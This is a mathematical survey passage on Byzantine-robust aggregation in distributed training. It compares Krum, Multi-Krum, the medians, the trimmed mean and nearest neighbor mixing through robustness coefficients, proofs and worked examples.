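For n = 10, f = 2 and z = 1, the two points are 0 and 1/4 and G² is 3/16, so the squared gradient is at least 1/64. The factor 1/4 in this bound appears because a training algorithm may return their midpoint, 1/8. An (f,κ)-robust rule must output 0 on the same numbers, because its error is measured against the honest variance, which is 0 in the first case.

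If κ is c times f/(n − 2f), the averaged bound κG² is within a factor 4c of the best worst-case error any training algorithm can achieve. But if κ stays near a constant as attackers become rare, as it does for Krum and both medians, the guarantee is far from optimal. With one attacker among 1,000 workers and κ = 1, κG² is about 4,000 times the lower bound.

The order of κ matters only if the honest workers hold different data. When G is 0, any finite κ lets the gradient go to zero at the rate 1/T, the standard rate for gradient descent on smooth non-convex costs.

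### Sampling noise and momentum

Full gradients are expensive, so the second theorem of Allouah and colleagues covers workers that use random batches and send momentums. Let v² bound the variance of the sampling noise and let β be the weight on past gradients. In expectation, the variance of the honest momentums is at most

$$3\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\left(1+\frac{1}{n-f}\right)v^2+3G^2 .$$

A β close to 1 makes the first part small, but the second part, which comes from differences in the data, stays at 3G² for any β. Multiplying the sum of the two parts by κ gives a bound on the squared error of the aggregate.

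The step size and β depend on T in the same way as in the (f,λ) theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues, and the server again returns a model drawn at random from the run. Its expected squared gradient is at most 36κG² plus a noise term of order

$$v\,\sqrt{\frac{L\,(Q(\theta_0)-Q^*)}{T}\left(\kappa+\frac{1}{n-f}\right)}$$

and terms that shrink at least as fast as 1/T. The earlier theorem had λ²(n − f) where κ stands here, and it required all workers to sample from the same data. For a rule with 80 honest workers and λ = √(κ/2), the earlier expression is 40κ. The new proof avoids the factor n − f because it bounds the honest variance directly.

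The noise version is weaker in that its bound holds only on average over the sampling of data and the choice of the returned model, whereas the gradient descent bound holds in every run. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether one can prove convergence with probability one.

### κ*: one number for each rule

A rule that is (f,κ)-robust for κ = 5 is also (f,κ)-robust for κ = 6 and κ = 100. A published κ is therefore only a sufficient value, and it depends on how carefully someone did the proof. The constants for the older criteria had the same defect. Bareilles and colleagues remove it by defining the coefficient as the worst ratio that can occur:

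$$\kappa^*(F)=\sup_{x_1,\dots,x_n,\;S}\;\frac{\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\Sigma_S}.$$

Bareilles and colleagues presented this definition at ICLR 2026. They set 0/0 to −∞, so inputs on which the honest vectors coincide and the rule returns their common value don't affect κ*. If the honest vectors coincide and the rule returns a different value, the ratio is infinite. Comparative gradient elimination can do this, so it has κ* = ∞.

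A rule is (f,κ)-robust exactly when κ ≥ κ*, so the convergence theorems hold with κ = κ* and the universal lower bound becomes κ* ≥ f/(n − 2f). For given n and f, κ* depends only on the rule. A better proof can tighten the known bounds on κ* but can't change its value.

κ* is hard to compute because a single input gives only a lower bound, and an upper bound needs a proof that covers all inputs. The ten-worker example shows that κ* is at least 1 for Krum and the medians and at least 1/9 for the trimmed mean. The input with eight zeros and two ones raises the trimmed mean's lower bound to 1/3. Bareilles and colleagues bound κ* from both sides for Krum and Multi-Krum, but the upper and lower bounds don't match. They leave the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean as open problems.

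They also criticize the 2023 paper for calling its coefficients tight when they are loose. The criticism is fair for the constants, but in their appendix Allouah and colleagues claim tightness only in order of magnitude, and their lower bounds support that claim when the Byzantine fraction is bounded away from one half.

### Networks without a server

The definition assumes that one server receives every vector and weights them equally. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, study machines that exchange vectors only with their neighbors in a network. In ordinary gossip, node i repeatedly moves toward its neighbors,

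$$x_i \leftarrow x_i-\eta\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-x_j),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between i and j, and η is a step size. Without attackers, all nodes converge to the average of their starting vectors.

A node could instead apply an (f,κ)-robust rule directly to its neighbors' vectors. In a sparse network this fails even if the rule is good, because the average over a few neighbors differs from the average over the whole network. The node should therefore aggregate the differences $z_j = x_i - x_j$, and the target is their weighted sum over the honest neighbors. Gaucher and colleagues call F a (b,ρ)-robust summation if, for all vectors, all weights and every set S such that the weights outside S add up to at most b,

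$$\Bigl\|F-\sum_{j\in S}w_jz_j\Bigr\|^2 \;\le\; \rho\, b\sum_{j\in S}w_j\|z_j\|^2 .$$

This condition is weaker than (f,κ)-robustness because its right-hand side contains the second moment of the honest vectors (their mean squared length) instead of their variance, and the second moment is never smaller than the variance. An (f,κ)-robust rule satisfies the condition with equal weights 1/(n − f), b = f/(n − f) and ρ = κ/b.

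The second moment would be a poor measure for a server. Eight identical gradients of length 1,000 have zero variance but a second moment of a million. In gossip, however, a difference of zero means that a neighbor agrees with the node, so the second moment of the differences goes to zero as the honest nodes approach one another.

Simpler rules can satisfy the weaker condition. Dropping the longest vectors is unsafe on a server, as in comparative gradient elimination, but dropping the longest differences is a robust summation with ρ = 4. Clipping achieves a better ρ = 2 by shortening long differences to a length that the node computes from the differences it receives.

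Whether gossip succeeds depends on the shape of the network as well as the number of attackers. Let $\mu_2$ be the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of its weighted Laplacian matrix. It is small if cutting a few links would split the network. Let b now be the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbors around any honest node. If 2ρb < $\mu_2$, one robust step brings the honest nodes closer, on average, to their original average. If $\mu_2$ ≤ 2b, every algorithm fails on some network with these values.

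When all nodes are connected with equal weights, that impossibility result applies once a third of the nodes are Byzantine. The clipping rule requires 4b < $\mu_2$, so its proof holds when fewer than a fifth are. With ten nodes, the proof covers one attacker, but the impossibility result doesn't rule out tolerating three. Repeating the step brings the honest nodes to agreement, but each repetition lets the attackers shift the honest average a little, and the shifts add up to a bounded bias.

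### Normalized steps and unsquared errors

The gradient descent theorem uses the step size 1/L, which requires one smoothness constant L for all models. Costs such as θ⁴ have no such constant, because their gradients change faster as they get larger. (L₀,L₁)-smoothness instead lets the gradient change at a rate of up to L₀ plus L₁ times its length. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) keep training stable by having the server divide the aggregate by the aggregate's length, so that every step has a length chosen in advance.

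This changes how the aggregation error enters the proof. In each round the cost falls by the step size times the length of the gradient, and the error takes back up to twice the step size times its own length. Neither is squared. They therefore replace both sides of the definition with lengths:

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\| \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\| .$$

With worker momentum, the smallest expected gradient norm over K rounds is then at most 4κζ plus terms of order $K^{-1/4}$, where ζ² is the same heterogeneity bound as G².

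The κ in this inequality is a different number from the one in (f,κ)-robustness, and it has a different lower limit. On the input with n − f zeros and f ones, the output must again be 0. For the honest set that contains the ones, the error is f/(n − f) and the average distance from the honest average is 2f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The ratio is

$$\frac{n-f}{2(n-2f)},$$

which is 2/3 for ten workers and two attackers and never falls below 1/2, even with one attacker among a million workers. The guarantee 4κζ is therefore never smaller than 2ζ.

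Bolatov and colleagues describe the term 4κζ as a fundamental limit. But the lower bound on the gradient norm for any algorithm is only about ½√(f/n)·G, which vanishes as attackers become rare. Taking the square root of the ordinary (f,κ) bound gives an aggregation error of order √κ·ζ, so a proof built on the squared definition might close most of the gap between the two, provided it handled the changing smoothness in the same way.

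### Byzantine training as descent with inexact gradients

The proof of the gradient descent theorem uses the aggregation rule only once, to bound the distance between R_t and the true gradient. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, build a general method on this observation. Optimization theory has long studied algorithms that receive an approximate gradient $\tilde g$ with

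$$\|\tilde g-\nabla Q(\theta)\|^2 \;\le\; \zeta^2+\alpha\,\|\nabla Q(\theta)\|^2 ,$$

where ζ² is now an absolute error and α a relative error. Suppose that the variance of the honest gradients at θ is at most G² + B²‖∇Q(θ)‖², an assumption that lets disagreement grow with the gradient. The output of an (f,κ)-robust rule is then an approximate gradient with ζ² = κG² and α = κB². The proof consists of inserting one inequality into the other, and afterwards any theorem about approximate gradients applies to Byzantine training.

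For a cost that is strongly convex with constant μ, a known result on approximate gradients shows that plain gradient descent reaches an excess cost of

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{\mu\,(1-\kappa B^2)}$$

if κB² < 1. An existing lower bound states that no algorithm can guarantee less than

$$\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f},$$

and that no guarantee is possible at all once f/n exceeds 1/(2 + B²). With ten workers and two attackers, this allows B² up to 3. For κ = c·f/(n − 2f) and a small enough Byzantine fraction, the two expressions differ by a factor of at most 16c. Gaucher and colleagues find this surprising, since the reduction discards everything about the attack except the size of the error, including which workers sent what. With sampling noise the server does need to follow individual workers over time, as momentum allows it to do.

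The reduction also allows faster methods. Plain gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to the condition number L/μ, while accelerated methods need a number proportional to its square root. Gaucher and colleagues prove that an accelerated method reaches the same order of final error as long as α is at most of order √(μ/L), where comparable earlier analyses required μ/L or less. The accelerated method still tolerates fewer attackers than plain gradient descent. In the worst case B² is of order L/μ, so the tolerable Byzantine fraction is of order μ/L for plain gradient descent and (μ/L)^{1.5} for the accelerated method. For a condition number of 100, these fractions are one in 100 and one in 1,000, ignoring constants.

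They also point out a weakness in the (f,κ) definition. The honest variance adds up the spread in every direction, so if each of d entries has noise of variance s², the definition permits a squared error of κds². Some robust estimators have an error that doesn't grow with d under such noise, but κ doesn't reflect this advantage. The reduction also works with these estimators, because it requires only a bound on the error, not the specific one κ provides.

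## How κ ranks Krum, Multi-Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean

The universal lower bound f/(n − 2f) turns up in the coefficient of every rule, so it helps to give it a short name, r. For ten workers and two attackers r is 1/3. The ratio (n − f)/(n − 2f), which also recurs, equals 1 + r. In 2023 Allouah and colleagues proved that four rules are (f,κ)-robust with these values:

| Rule | Proven κ | n = 10, f = 2 | n = 1,000, f = 2 |
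|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 2.67 | 0.012 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 8.00 | 6.01 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 7.11 | 4.02 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 7.11 | 4.02 |

As the fraction of attackers approaches 0, κ also approaches 0 for the trimmed mean, but it approaches 6 for Krum and Multi-Krum and 4 for the medians. All of these κ values are upper bounds on κ*.

### Why the number of coordinates drops out

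Squared errors and variances both add up over a vector's entries, so for the two coordinate-wise rules it is enough to study single numbers.

Bolatov and colleagues, who use unsquared distances on both sides of the definition, multiply the coordinate-wise median's coefficient by √d and call this a known limitation of such rules. The factor is avoidable, because a one-dimensional bound with coefficient κ carries over to d entries with the same κ. Let $a_k$ be the average absolute deviation of the honest values in entry k. The error in entry k is at most $\kappa a_k$, so the error vector has length at most κ‖a‖. The vector a is the average of n − f vectors, one for each honest worker, and each vector's length is that worker's distance from the honest average. An average of vectors is never longer than the average of their lengths, so ‖a‖ is at most the average of these distances.

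### The 2023 upper bounds

For the trimmed mean, take a single entry and let I be the set of n − 2f values that the rule keeps. The honest deviations from $\bar{x}_S$ add up to zero, so subtracting them changes nothing:

$$F-\bar{x}_S=\frac{1}{n-2f}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in I\setminus S}(x_i-\bar{x}_S)-\sum_{i\in S\setminus I}(x_i-\bar{x}_S)\Bigr).$$

The first sum runs over the Byzantine values that survived trimming, at most f of them, and the second runs over the honest values that the server dropped, at most 2f. The square of a sum of 3f terms is at most 3f times the sum of their squares, and the squares of the dropped honest values add up to at most (n − f)Σ_S.

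The Byzantine survivors are limited by the honest values dropped on either side of them. If q Byzantine values survive, at most f − q of the f values dropped at the top are Byzantine, so at least q are honest, and the same holds at the bottom. Each survivor can therefore be paired with one dropped honest value above it and one below it, with no honest value used twice. One of the two lies at least as far from $\bar{x}_S$ as the survivor does. The survivors' squares thus add up to no more than those of the dropped honest values, and

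$$(F-\bar{x}_S)^2 \le \frac{3f}{(n-2f)^2}\cdot 2(n-f)\,\Sigma_S = 6r(1+r)\,\Sigma_S .$$

The triangle-inequality argument from the bucketing proof also works for the geometric median of the received vectors themselves. Let R be the median's distance from the honest average and $d_i$ the distance of honest vector i from that average. With n − f honest and f Byzantine vectors in place of the clean and contaminated buckets, the argument gives

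$$R \le \frac{2}{n-2f}\sum_{i\in S}d_i = 2(1+r)\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}d_i .$$

The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so squaring the bound gives κ = 4(1 + r)². The geometric median is the ordinary median in one dimension, so the argument over entries gives the coordinate-wise median the same κ.

Krum's bound starts from the scores. Write $q_i$ for vector i's score divided by n − f, which is its mean squared distance to its n − f nearest vectors. For an honest vector this is at most its mean squared distance to the honest set, and the average of those distances over the honest set is 2Σ_S. The winner w has the lowest score, so $q_w$ ≤ 2Σ_S. At least n − 2f of its neighbors are honest, and for each such neighbor $x_j$ and any α > 0,

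$$\|w-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \le (1+\alpha)\|w-x_j\|^2+\Bigl(1+\frac1\alpha\Bigr)\|x_j-\bar{x}_S\|^2 .$$

Averaging over the honest neighbors costs a factor of at most 1 + r, because they may number only n − 2f. The result is

$$\|w-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \le (1+r)\Bigl(2(1+\alpha)+1+\frac1\alpha\Bigr)\Sigma_S .$$

Allouah and colleagues set α = 1 and get a bound of 6(1 + r). Bareilles and colleagues use the best value, α = 1/√2, and get (√2 + 1)²(1 + r), or about 5.83(1 + r). For ten workers and two attackers, this lowers the bound from 8 to 7.77.

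### Krum and the medians can't have a small κ

The ten-worker example generalizes to any number of workers. Half of the honest workers send −1, the other half send +1, and every attacker sends +1. A single attacker is enough to give +1 a majority, so Krum and both medians output 1. If n − f is even, the honest average is 0 and the honest variance is 1, so κ* is at least 1. If n − f is odd, one more honest worker sends +1 than −1, and the ratio is

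$$1-\frac{2}{n-f+1}.$$

Allouah and colleagues conclude that κ is at least 1/3 in every case. Since an odd n − f is at least 3 here, their construction gives a stronger lower bound of 1/2. With one attacker among a million workers, the bound is practically 1, while r is about one in a million. Because these are lower bounds on κ, the three rules are not order-optimal, and a tighter analysis cannot make them so.

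Bareilles and colleagues give a lower bound for Krum that grows with the number of attackers. It is (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) for even n and (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1) for odd n. With ten workers and three attackers, the attackers can join three honest workers and outvote the other four, which gives 4/3. With two attackers the formula gives 1, the same as the half-and-half input. In their comparison table, Bareilles and colleagues attribute only the universal lower bound for Krum to the 2023 paper, overlooking that input.

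For even n, a near tie between two groups of equal size does more damage. In an example with n = 10 and f = 2, three honest workers and both attackers send (1, 0), four honest workers send (0, 0), and the last honest worker sends (0, ε) for a tiny ε. Krum scores each vector by its distances to the eight nearest vectors, counting itself, so every vector needs three from the other group. The five vectors at (1, 0) have no distance between them, so they score best and Krum selects (1, 0). The geometric median is also (1, 0), because five vectors sit exactly there and the other five pull in slightly different directions, with a combined strength just below 5. As ε shrinks, the squared error approaches 25/64 and the honest variance approaches 15/64, so κ* is at least 5/3 for both rules. The same construction gives a lower bound of n/(n − 2f) for any even n.

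### Exact coefficients for the coordinate-wise rules

Bareilles and colleagues left κ* open for the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median, but both values follow from a short argument about how far the honest average can move when some honest vectors are left out.

Let U be k of the n − f honest vectors and let a be the difference between their average and $\bar{x}_S$. The remaining n − f − k vectors must balance them, so their average deviation has length k‖a‖/(n − f − k). In each group, the mean squared deviation is at least the square of the mean deviation. Adding the two groups gives

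$$(n-f)\,\Sigma_S \ge k\|a\|^2+\frac{k^2\|a\|^2}{n-f-k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|a\|^2 \le \frac{n-f-k}{k}\,\Sigma_S .$$

In one entry of the trimmed mean, raising a Byzantine value never lowers the output, so the output is highest when all f Byzantine values lie above every honest one. The server then drops those f values and the f lowest honest ones, and averages the n − 2f highest honest values. By the inequality with k = n − 2f, the squared error is at most f/(n − 2f) = r times the variance. The same bound holds for the lowest output by symmetry. No rule can have a κ below r, so the trimmed mean is optimal, with κ* = r exactly in any dimension.

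With ten workers and two attackers, the published κ of 6r(1 + r) was eight times too large. Correcting it reduces the κG² term for the average over all rounds in the gradient descent theorem from 2.67G² to G²/3. This is four times G²/12, the lower bound for any training algorithm.

The coordinate-wise median is a trimmed mean with as much trimming as possible: it drops all but the middle value, or all but the middle two if n is even, and averages what is left. So let the server drop t values at each end, with t at least f. When the Byzantine values are all at the top, the server also drops t − f of the highest honest values, which can only lower the output. The output is therefore at most the average of the n − f − t highest honest values, and

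$$\kappa^* = \frac{t}{n-f-t}.$$

The bound is attained when t honest workers send 0 and everyone else, including the attackers, sends 1. With ten workers, two of them attackers, κ* is 0.33 for t = 2, 0.6 for t = 3 and 1 for t = 4, where the rule is the median. For large n, the median's κ* is about n/(n − 2f). With 100 workers, 20 of them attackers, it is 49/31, or about 1.58, the same ratio as in the earlier example with a 49 to 31 split.

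The formula also gives the loss of robustness from overestimating the number of attackers. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* proves that any rule with a finite coefficient against f̂ attackers has a κ of at least f̂/(n − f − f̂) when only f are present. The paper shows that a version of Krum applied after nearest neighbor mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this bound. The trimmed mean with t = f̂ matches the bound exactly.

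The experiments in that paper fit the formula. Sixteen workers, four of them attackers sending random noise, trained a network on small color photographs with the trimmed mean. When the honest workers' data differed strongly, accuracy was 54.6 percent with t = 4 and 43.7 percent with t = 7, which for 16 workers is the median. The formula's κ* is 0.5 at t = 4 and 1.4 at t = 7. When the workers' data were similar, the same change in t lowered accuracy by less than two points, as expected if the damage scales with κG². Setting t below the number of attackers was far worse. With t = 3, accuracy on the strongly differing data was 11.5 percent, close to guessing among ten classes.

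The inequality for left-out vectors improves Krum's bound too. Let U be the winner's honest neighbors. The squared distance from the winner to their average is at most their mean squared distance from it, which is at most 2(1 + r)Σ_S. Their average is within √(rΣ_S) of the honest average. Together,

$$\kappa^*(\mathrm{Krum}) \le \bigl(\sqrt{2(1+r)}+\sqrt{r}\bigr)^2 .$$

For ten workers and two attackers, this is 4.89 instead of 7.77. As attackers become rare, it approaches 2 instead of 5.83, which is still above the lower bound of about 1.

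### Multi-Krum

*Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) asked whether Multi-Krum inherits Krum's resilience when it averages about n − f vectors. Bareilles and colleagues answer in terms of κ*. Their upper bound is never worse than their bound for Krum, and with m = n − f it is

$$\kappa^* \le (1+r)\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}}+\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2 .$$

The paper's Theorem 1 prints this inequality the wrong way round, with ≥, but its proof establishes ≤.

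For n > 3f they also prove a lower bound of 4r, using f honest workers at −1, n − 2f honest workers at 0 and f attackers just below +1. Multi-Krum selects the workers at 0, which have the lowest scores, and the attackers, but drops the honest workers at −1 because they are slightly farther from 0 than the attackers are. In the ten-worker case the output is 0.25, the honest average is −0.25 and the variance is 3/16, so the ratio of squared error to variance is 4/3. Their appendix has a version for other values of m, but it contains a mistake in the error term and gives only 1.02 for this case.

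The choice of m in Multi-Krum matters more than the upper bounds suggest. When attackers are few, the 2026 bound starts to improve on Krum's once m exceeds about 0.17n. But on the half-and-half input, about (n + f)/2 vectors equal +1. If m is no larger than that, Multi-Krum selects only from these vectors and outputs 1, just as Krum does. For larger m, the output is (n + f − m)/m if n − f is even. Even with m = 3n/4, κ* is at least 1/9, however few the attackers. κ* can be of order f/n only if m is close to n.

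Even with m = n − f, the upper bound tends to 1 and the lower bound to 0 as f/n approaches 0. With 100 workers and two attackers, the upper bound is 1.50 and the lower bound is 0.083. The paper therefore doesn't determine whether Multi-Krum is order-optimal.

It is, and two lemmas from the same paper are enough to show it. No published version of the argument seems to exist, so here it is in full. The 2026 proof loses accuracy because it bounds the contribution of every selected honest vector, although almost all of these vectors appear in both averages and cancel. Let M be the selected set. M and S both have n − f members, so each contains the same number u ≤ f of vectors that the other lacks, and

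$$\bar{x}_M-\bar{x}_S=\frac{1}{n-f}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in M\setminus S}(x_i-\bar{x}_S)-\sum_{i\in S\setminus M}(x_i-\bar{x}_S)\Bigr).$$

There are 2u terms, so the squared length is at most 2u/(n − f)² times the sum of their squared lengths. The honest terms contribute at most (n − f)Σ_S. For the selected Byzantine vectors, Lemma 3 of the paper is the inequality from Krum's proof, stated for any vector:

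$$\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \le (1+r)\Bigl((1+\alpha)\,q_i+\Bigl(1+\frac1\alpha\Bigr)\Sigma_S\Bigr).$$

Lemma 2 says that the selected vectors' average $q_i$ is at most 2Σ_S, so the scores in M \ S add up to at most 2(n − f)Σ_S. Summing over these u vectors and choosing the best α gives $(1+r)\bigl(\sqrt{2(n-f)}+\sqrt{u}\bigr)^2\Sigma_S$. With u ≤ f,

$$\kappa^* \le \frac{2f}{n-f}\left(1+\frac{\bigl(\sqrt{2(n-f)}+\sqrt{f}\bigr)^2}{n-2f}\right).$$

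For small f/n this bound is about 6f/n, so Multi-Krum with m = n − f is order-optimal when the Byzantine fraction stays a fixed distance below one half. For ten workers and two attackers, the bound is 2.94, compared with 4.43 from the 2026 formula. For 100 workers and two attackers, it is 0.14 instead of 1.50.

The constant 6 can still come down to 4. Every selected vector has a score no higher than any vector left out, so the scores in M \ S add up to no more than those in S \ M. An honest vector's $q_i$ is at most Σ_S + $d_i^2$, so that total is at most nΣ_S, where Lemma 2 allowed 2(n − f)Σ_S. The inequality for left-out vectors can also replace Lemma 3, as it did for Krum, which gives

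$$\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\| \le \sqrt{(1+r)\,q_i}+\sqrt{r\,\Sigma_S}.$$

Bounding the two sums separately and adding their lengths then yields

$$\kappa^* \le \frac{f}{(n-f)^2}\Bigl(\sqrt{n-f}+\sqrt{(1+r)\,n}+\sqrt{rf}\Bigr)^2 .$$

The upper bound on Multi-Krum's κ is 1.66 for ten workers and two attackers. For 100 workers and two attackers it is 0.085, just above the lower bound of 0.083. Both bounds approach 4f/n as f/n falls, so with few attackers Multi-Krum's worst case is about four times that of the trimmed mean.

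### The resulting order

The table compares the best published upper bounds with the range in which κ* must lie. The ranges follow from the arguments above, and a single number in place of a range means that κ* is known exactly.

| Rule | Published bound, n = 10, f = 2 | κ*, n = 10, f = 2 | Published bound, n = 100, f = 10 | κ*, n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
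| Trimmed mean | 2.67 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.125 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | 4.43 | 1.33 to 1.66 | 2.62 | 0.50 to 0.56 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 7.11 | 1 | 5.06 | 1.20 |
| Geometric median | 7.11 | 1.67 to 7.11 | 5.06 | 1.25 to 5.06 |
| Krum | 7.77 | 1.67 to 4.89 | 6.56 | 1.25 to 3.44 |

The trimmed mean ranks first under both measures. The published bounds put Multi-Krum second in both settings, but with ten workers and two attackers the coordinate-wise median has the smaller κ*. With 100 workers and ten attackers, Multi-Krum is ahead of the median by a factor of more than two. In the smaller group, Multi-Krum ranks just ahead of Krum, since its upper limit is 1.664 and Krum's lower limit is 1.667.

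Upper bounds can rank rules in the wrong order, as Krum and the coordinate-wise median show. The 2023 upper bounds are 6(1 + r) for Krum and 4(1 + r)² for the medians. They are equal at r = 1/2, and they rank the medians ahead of Krum when n is greater than 4f and behind it when n is smaller. For ten workers and three attackers, the bounds are 10.5 for Krum and 12.25 for the medians, but the coordinate-wise median's κ* is exactly 4/3 and Krum's is at least 2.5. The 2026 lower bound for Krum is the same expression as the coordinate-wise median's exact κ*, for even and odd n alike, so the coordinate-wise median is never behind Krum on this criterion. The order of Krum and the geometric median is unknown because the ranges for their κ* overlap.

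A small κ* does not guarantee the best result in a given experiment. Allouah and colleagues tested each rule against five attacks, training on handwritten digits with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and data that differed strongly between workers. Here κ* is 0.44 for the trimmed mean and at least 1.6 for the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and Krum. Yet the geometric median's worst accuracy over the five attacks was 57.9 percent, compared with 27.5 for the trimmed mean, 19.5 for the coordinate-wise median and 10.2 for Krum. κ* describes the worst input in a single round, and none of the five attacks is designed to produce that input for a particular rule.

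## Nearest neighbor mixing: averaging each update with its neighbors first

Krum and the medians keep a κ of about 1 or more even when attackers are rare, because they side with the largest or most central group of vectors and ignore the rest. Bucketing repairs this, but only on average over its random shuffles. Allouah and colleagues proposed a pre-aggregation step that involves no randomness. Nearest neighbor mixing (NNM) replaces each received vector by the average of its n − f nearest vectors, itself included:

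$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j \in N_i} x_j ,$$

where $N_i$ holds the n − f vectors nearest to $x_i$. The server then applies Krum, a median or another rule to $y_1,\dots,y_n$.

NNM returns as many vectors as it receives, so the next rule still has to tolerate f Byzantine workers out of n, whereas bucketing leaves fewer vectors and a larger contaminated share. If f is 0, every neighborhood contains all n vectors, so every $y_i$ is the plain mean, and any rule that returns the shared value when its inputs are identical returns the mean. NNM therefore removes the failure that Krum and the medians have even without attackers.

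The server computes the distance between every pair of vectors, which is 45 distances with ten workers. Each distance takes O(d) operations, so NNM takes O(dn²) time. Krum and Multi-Krum also take O(dn²) time, but the coordinate-wise median takes O(dn) and the trimmed mean O(dn log n), so when NNM is combined with either of those two, the mixing takes most of the time. Allouah and colleagues stress that the running time grows only linearly with d, which can be in the millions, and suggest approximate neighbor search for large n.

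In an earlier scheme for networks without a server, each honest node averages the vectors nearest to its own. A server has no vector it can trust, so it has to do this averaging around every vector it receives, including the Byzantine ones.

### The ten-worker example, and an attack on the mixing

Four of the ten received values are −1 and six are +1. The eight values nearest to a +1 are the six +1s and two −1s, so each +1 is replaced by their average, 4/8 = 0.5. The eight nearest to a −1 are four −1s and four +1s, so each −1 becomes 0. The median of four 0s and six 0.5s is 0.5, so mixing reduces the median's squared error from 1 to 0.25. Krum and the geometric median also output 0.5 on these mixed values.

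The trimmed mean doesn't improve. It drops two 0s and two 0.5s and averages the rest, which gives 1/3 again. Mixing shrinks the gap between the two groups from 2 to 0.5, but it also moves the average of the honest workers' vectors from 0 to 0.25, because both attackers are in the neighborhood of every +1. The trimmed mean is now 1/12 from the new average, but that average has moved by 1/4, so the trimmed mean is still 1/3 from the original one. The same happens for any n and f with inputs of this form.

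The attackers in this calculation still send what worked against the plain median. They can do better by sending 2.99. That value is slightly closer to +1 than −1 is, so the neighborhood of each +1 consists of four copies of +1, both attackers and two copies of −1, and its average is almost 1. The attackers' own vectors mix to the same value. The table gives the outputs, which are also the errors because the honest average is 0:

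| Both attackers send | Median | Median after NNM | Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean after NNM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2.99 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

When two of ten workers are attackers, mixing therefore does not protect the median against attackers who expect it, and it doubles the error of the trimmed mean. Mixing works much better when attackers are rare. With 100 workers, 49 honest ones in each camp and two attackers, the plain median still outputs 1. After NNM it outputs 0.04 if the attackers send +1 and 0.08 if they send just under 3.

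Mixing can't replace a robust aggregation rule. If one attacker sends 9,999 and the other sends +1, the outlier's neighborhood average is about 1,250. The plain mean of the mixed vectors is then 125, while their median is 0.25.

### The proof

The theorem of Allouah and colleagues states that if F is (f,κ)-robust, then applying NNM and then F is (f,κ′)-robust with

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

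The proof begins with a single neighborhood. Take any point μ, let N be its n − f nearest vectors and $y_\mu$ their average. As in the proof for Multi-Krum, N and S each contain the same number u ≤ f of vectors that the other lacks, and the vectors they share cancel:

$$y_\mu-\bar{x}_S=\frac{1}{n-f}\Bigl(\sum_{j\in N\setminus S}(x_j-\mu)-\sum_{j\in S\setminus N}(x_j-\mu)\Bigr).$$

There are 2u terms, so the squared length of their sum is at most 2u times the sum of their squared lengths. A Byzantine vector is in N only if it is at least as close to μ as every honest vector left out. The u Byzantine terms therefore contribute no more than the u honest ones, and

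$$\|y_\mu-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \frac{4f}{(n-f)^2}\sum_{j\in S\setminus N}\|x_j-\mu\|^2 \le \frac{4f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in S}\|x_j-\mu\|^2 .$$

The factor f/(n − f) appears because at most f honest vectors are missing from the neighborhood, however far away the attackers are. The constant 4 cannot be smaller. Let μ be 0, put n − 2f honest workers at 0 and f at 1, and let all attackers send a value just above −1. The neighborhood of 0 then contains the attackers instead of the honest workers at 1. Its average is about −f/(n − f), the honest average is f/(n − f), and the squared distance between them approaches the bound as the attackers' value approaches −1.

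Now let each honest vector in turn be μ, and average the bound over S. As in Krum's proof, the mean squared distance between honest vectors is 2Σ_S. Hence

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|y_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,\Sigma_S .$$

The left side is the sum of the variance V of the honest workers' mixed vectors around their own average $\bar{y}_S$ and the squared bias b², where b is the distance from $\bar{y}_S$ to the true target $\bar{x}_S$. The bound has to cover both because a mixing step that made all the vectors equal to the wrong value would have zero variance but still be useless.

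It remains to apply F. Since F is (f,κ)-robust, its output lies within √(κV) of $\bar{y}_S$, and so within √(κV) + b of $\bar{x}_S$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\bigl(\sqrt{\kappa V}+b\bigr)^2 \le (\kappa+1)(V+b^2),$$

and the previous bound on V + b² completes the proof.

In the ten-worker example with both attackers at +1, V and b² are both 1/16. The median has κ* = 1, so the last inequality bounds the squared error by 2 · 1/8 = 0.25, which equals the actual error. All of the slack on this input comes from the middle of the proof, where V + b² is bounded by 2 but equals only 1/8.

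Combined with the gradient descent theorem, the result gives a lasting error of order (f/n)·G² for every rule whose κ stays bounded. This matches the lower bound for any training algorithm up to a constant factor. The version of the theorem with sampling noise and momentum also carries over.

### When the bound certifies an improvement

The new coefficient is smaller than the old one only if κ(n − 9f) > 8f. That requires n > 9f and

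$$\kappa > \frac{8f}{n-9f}.$$

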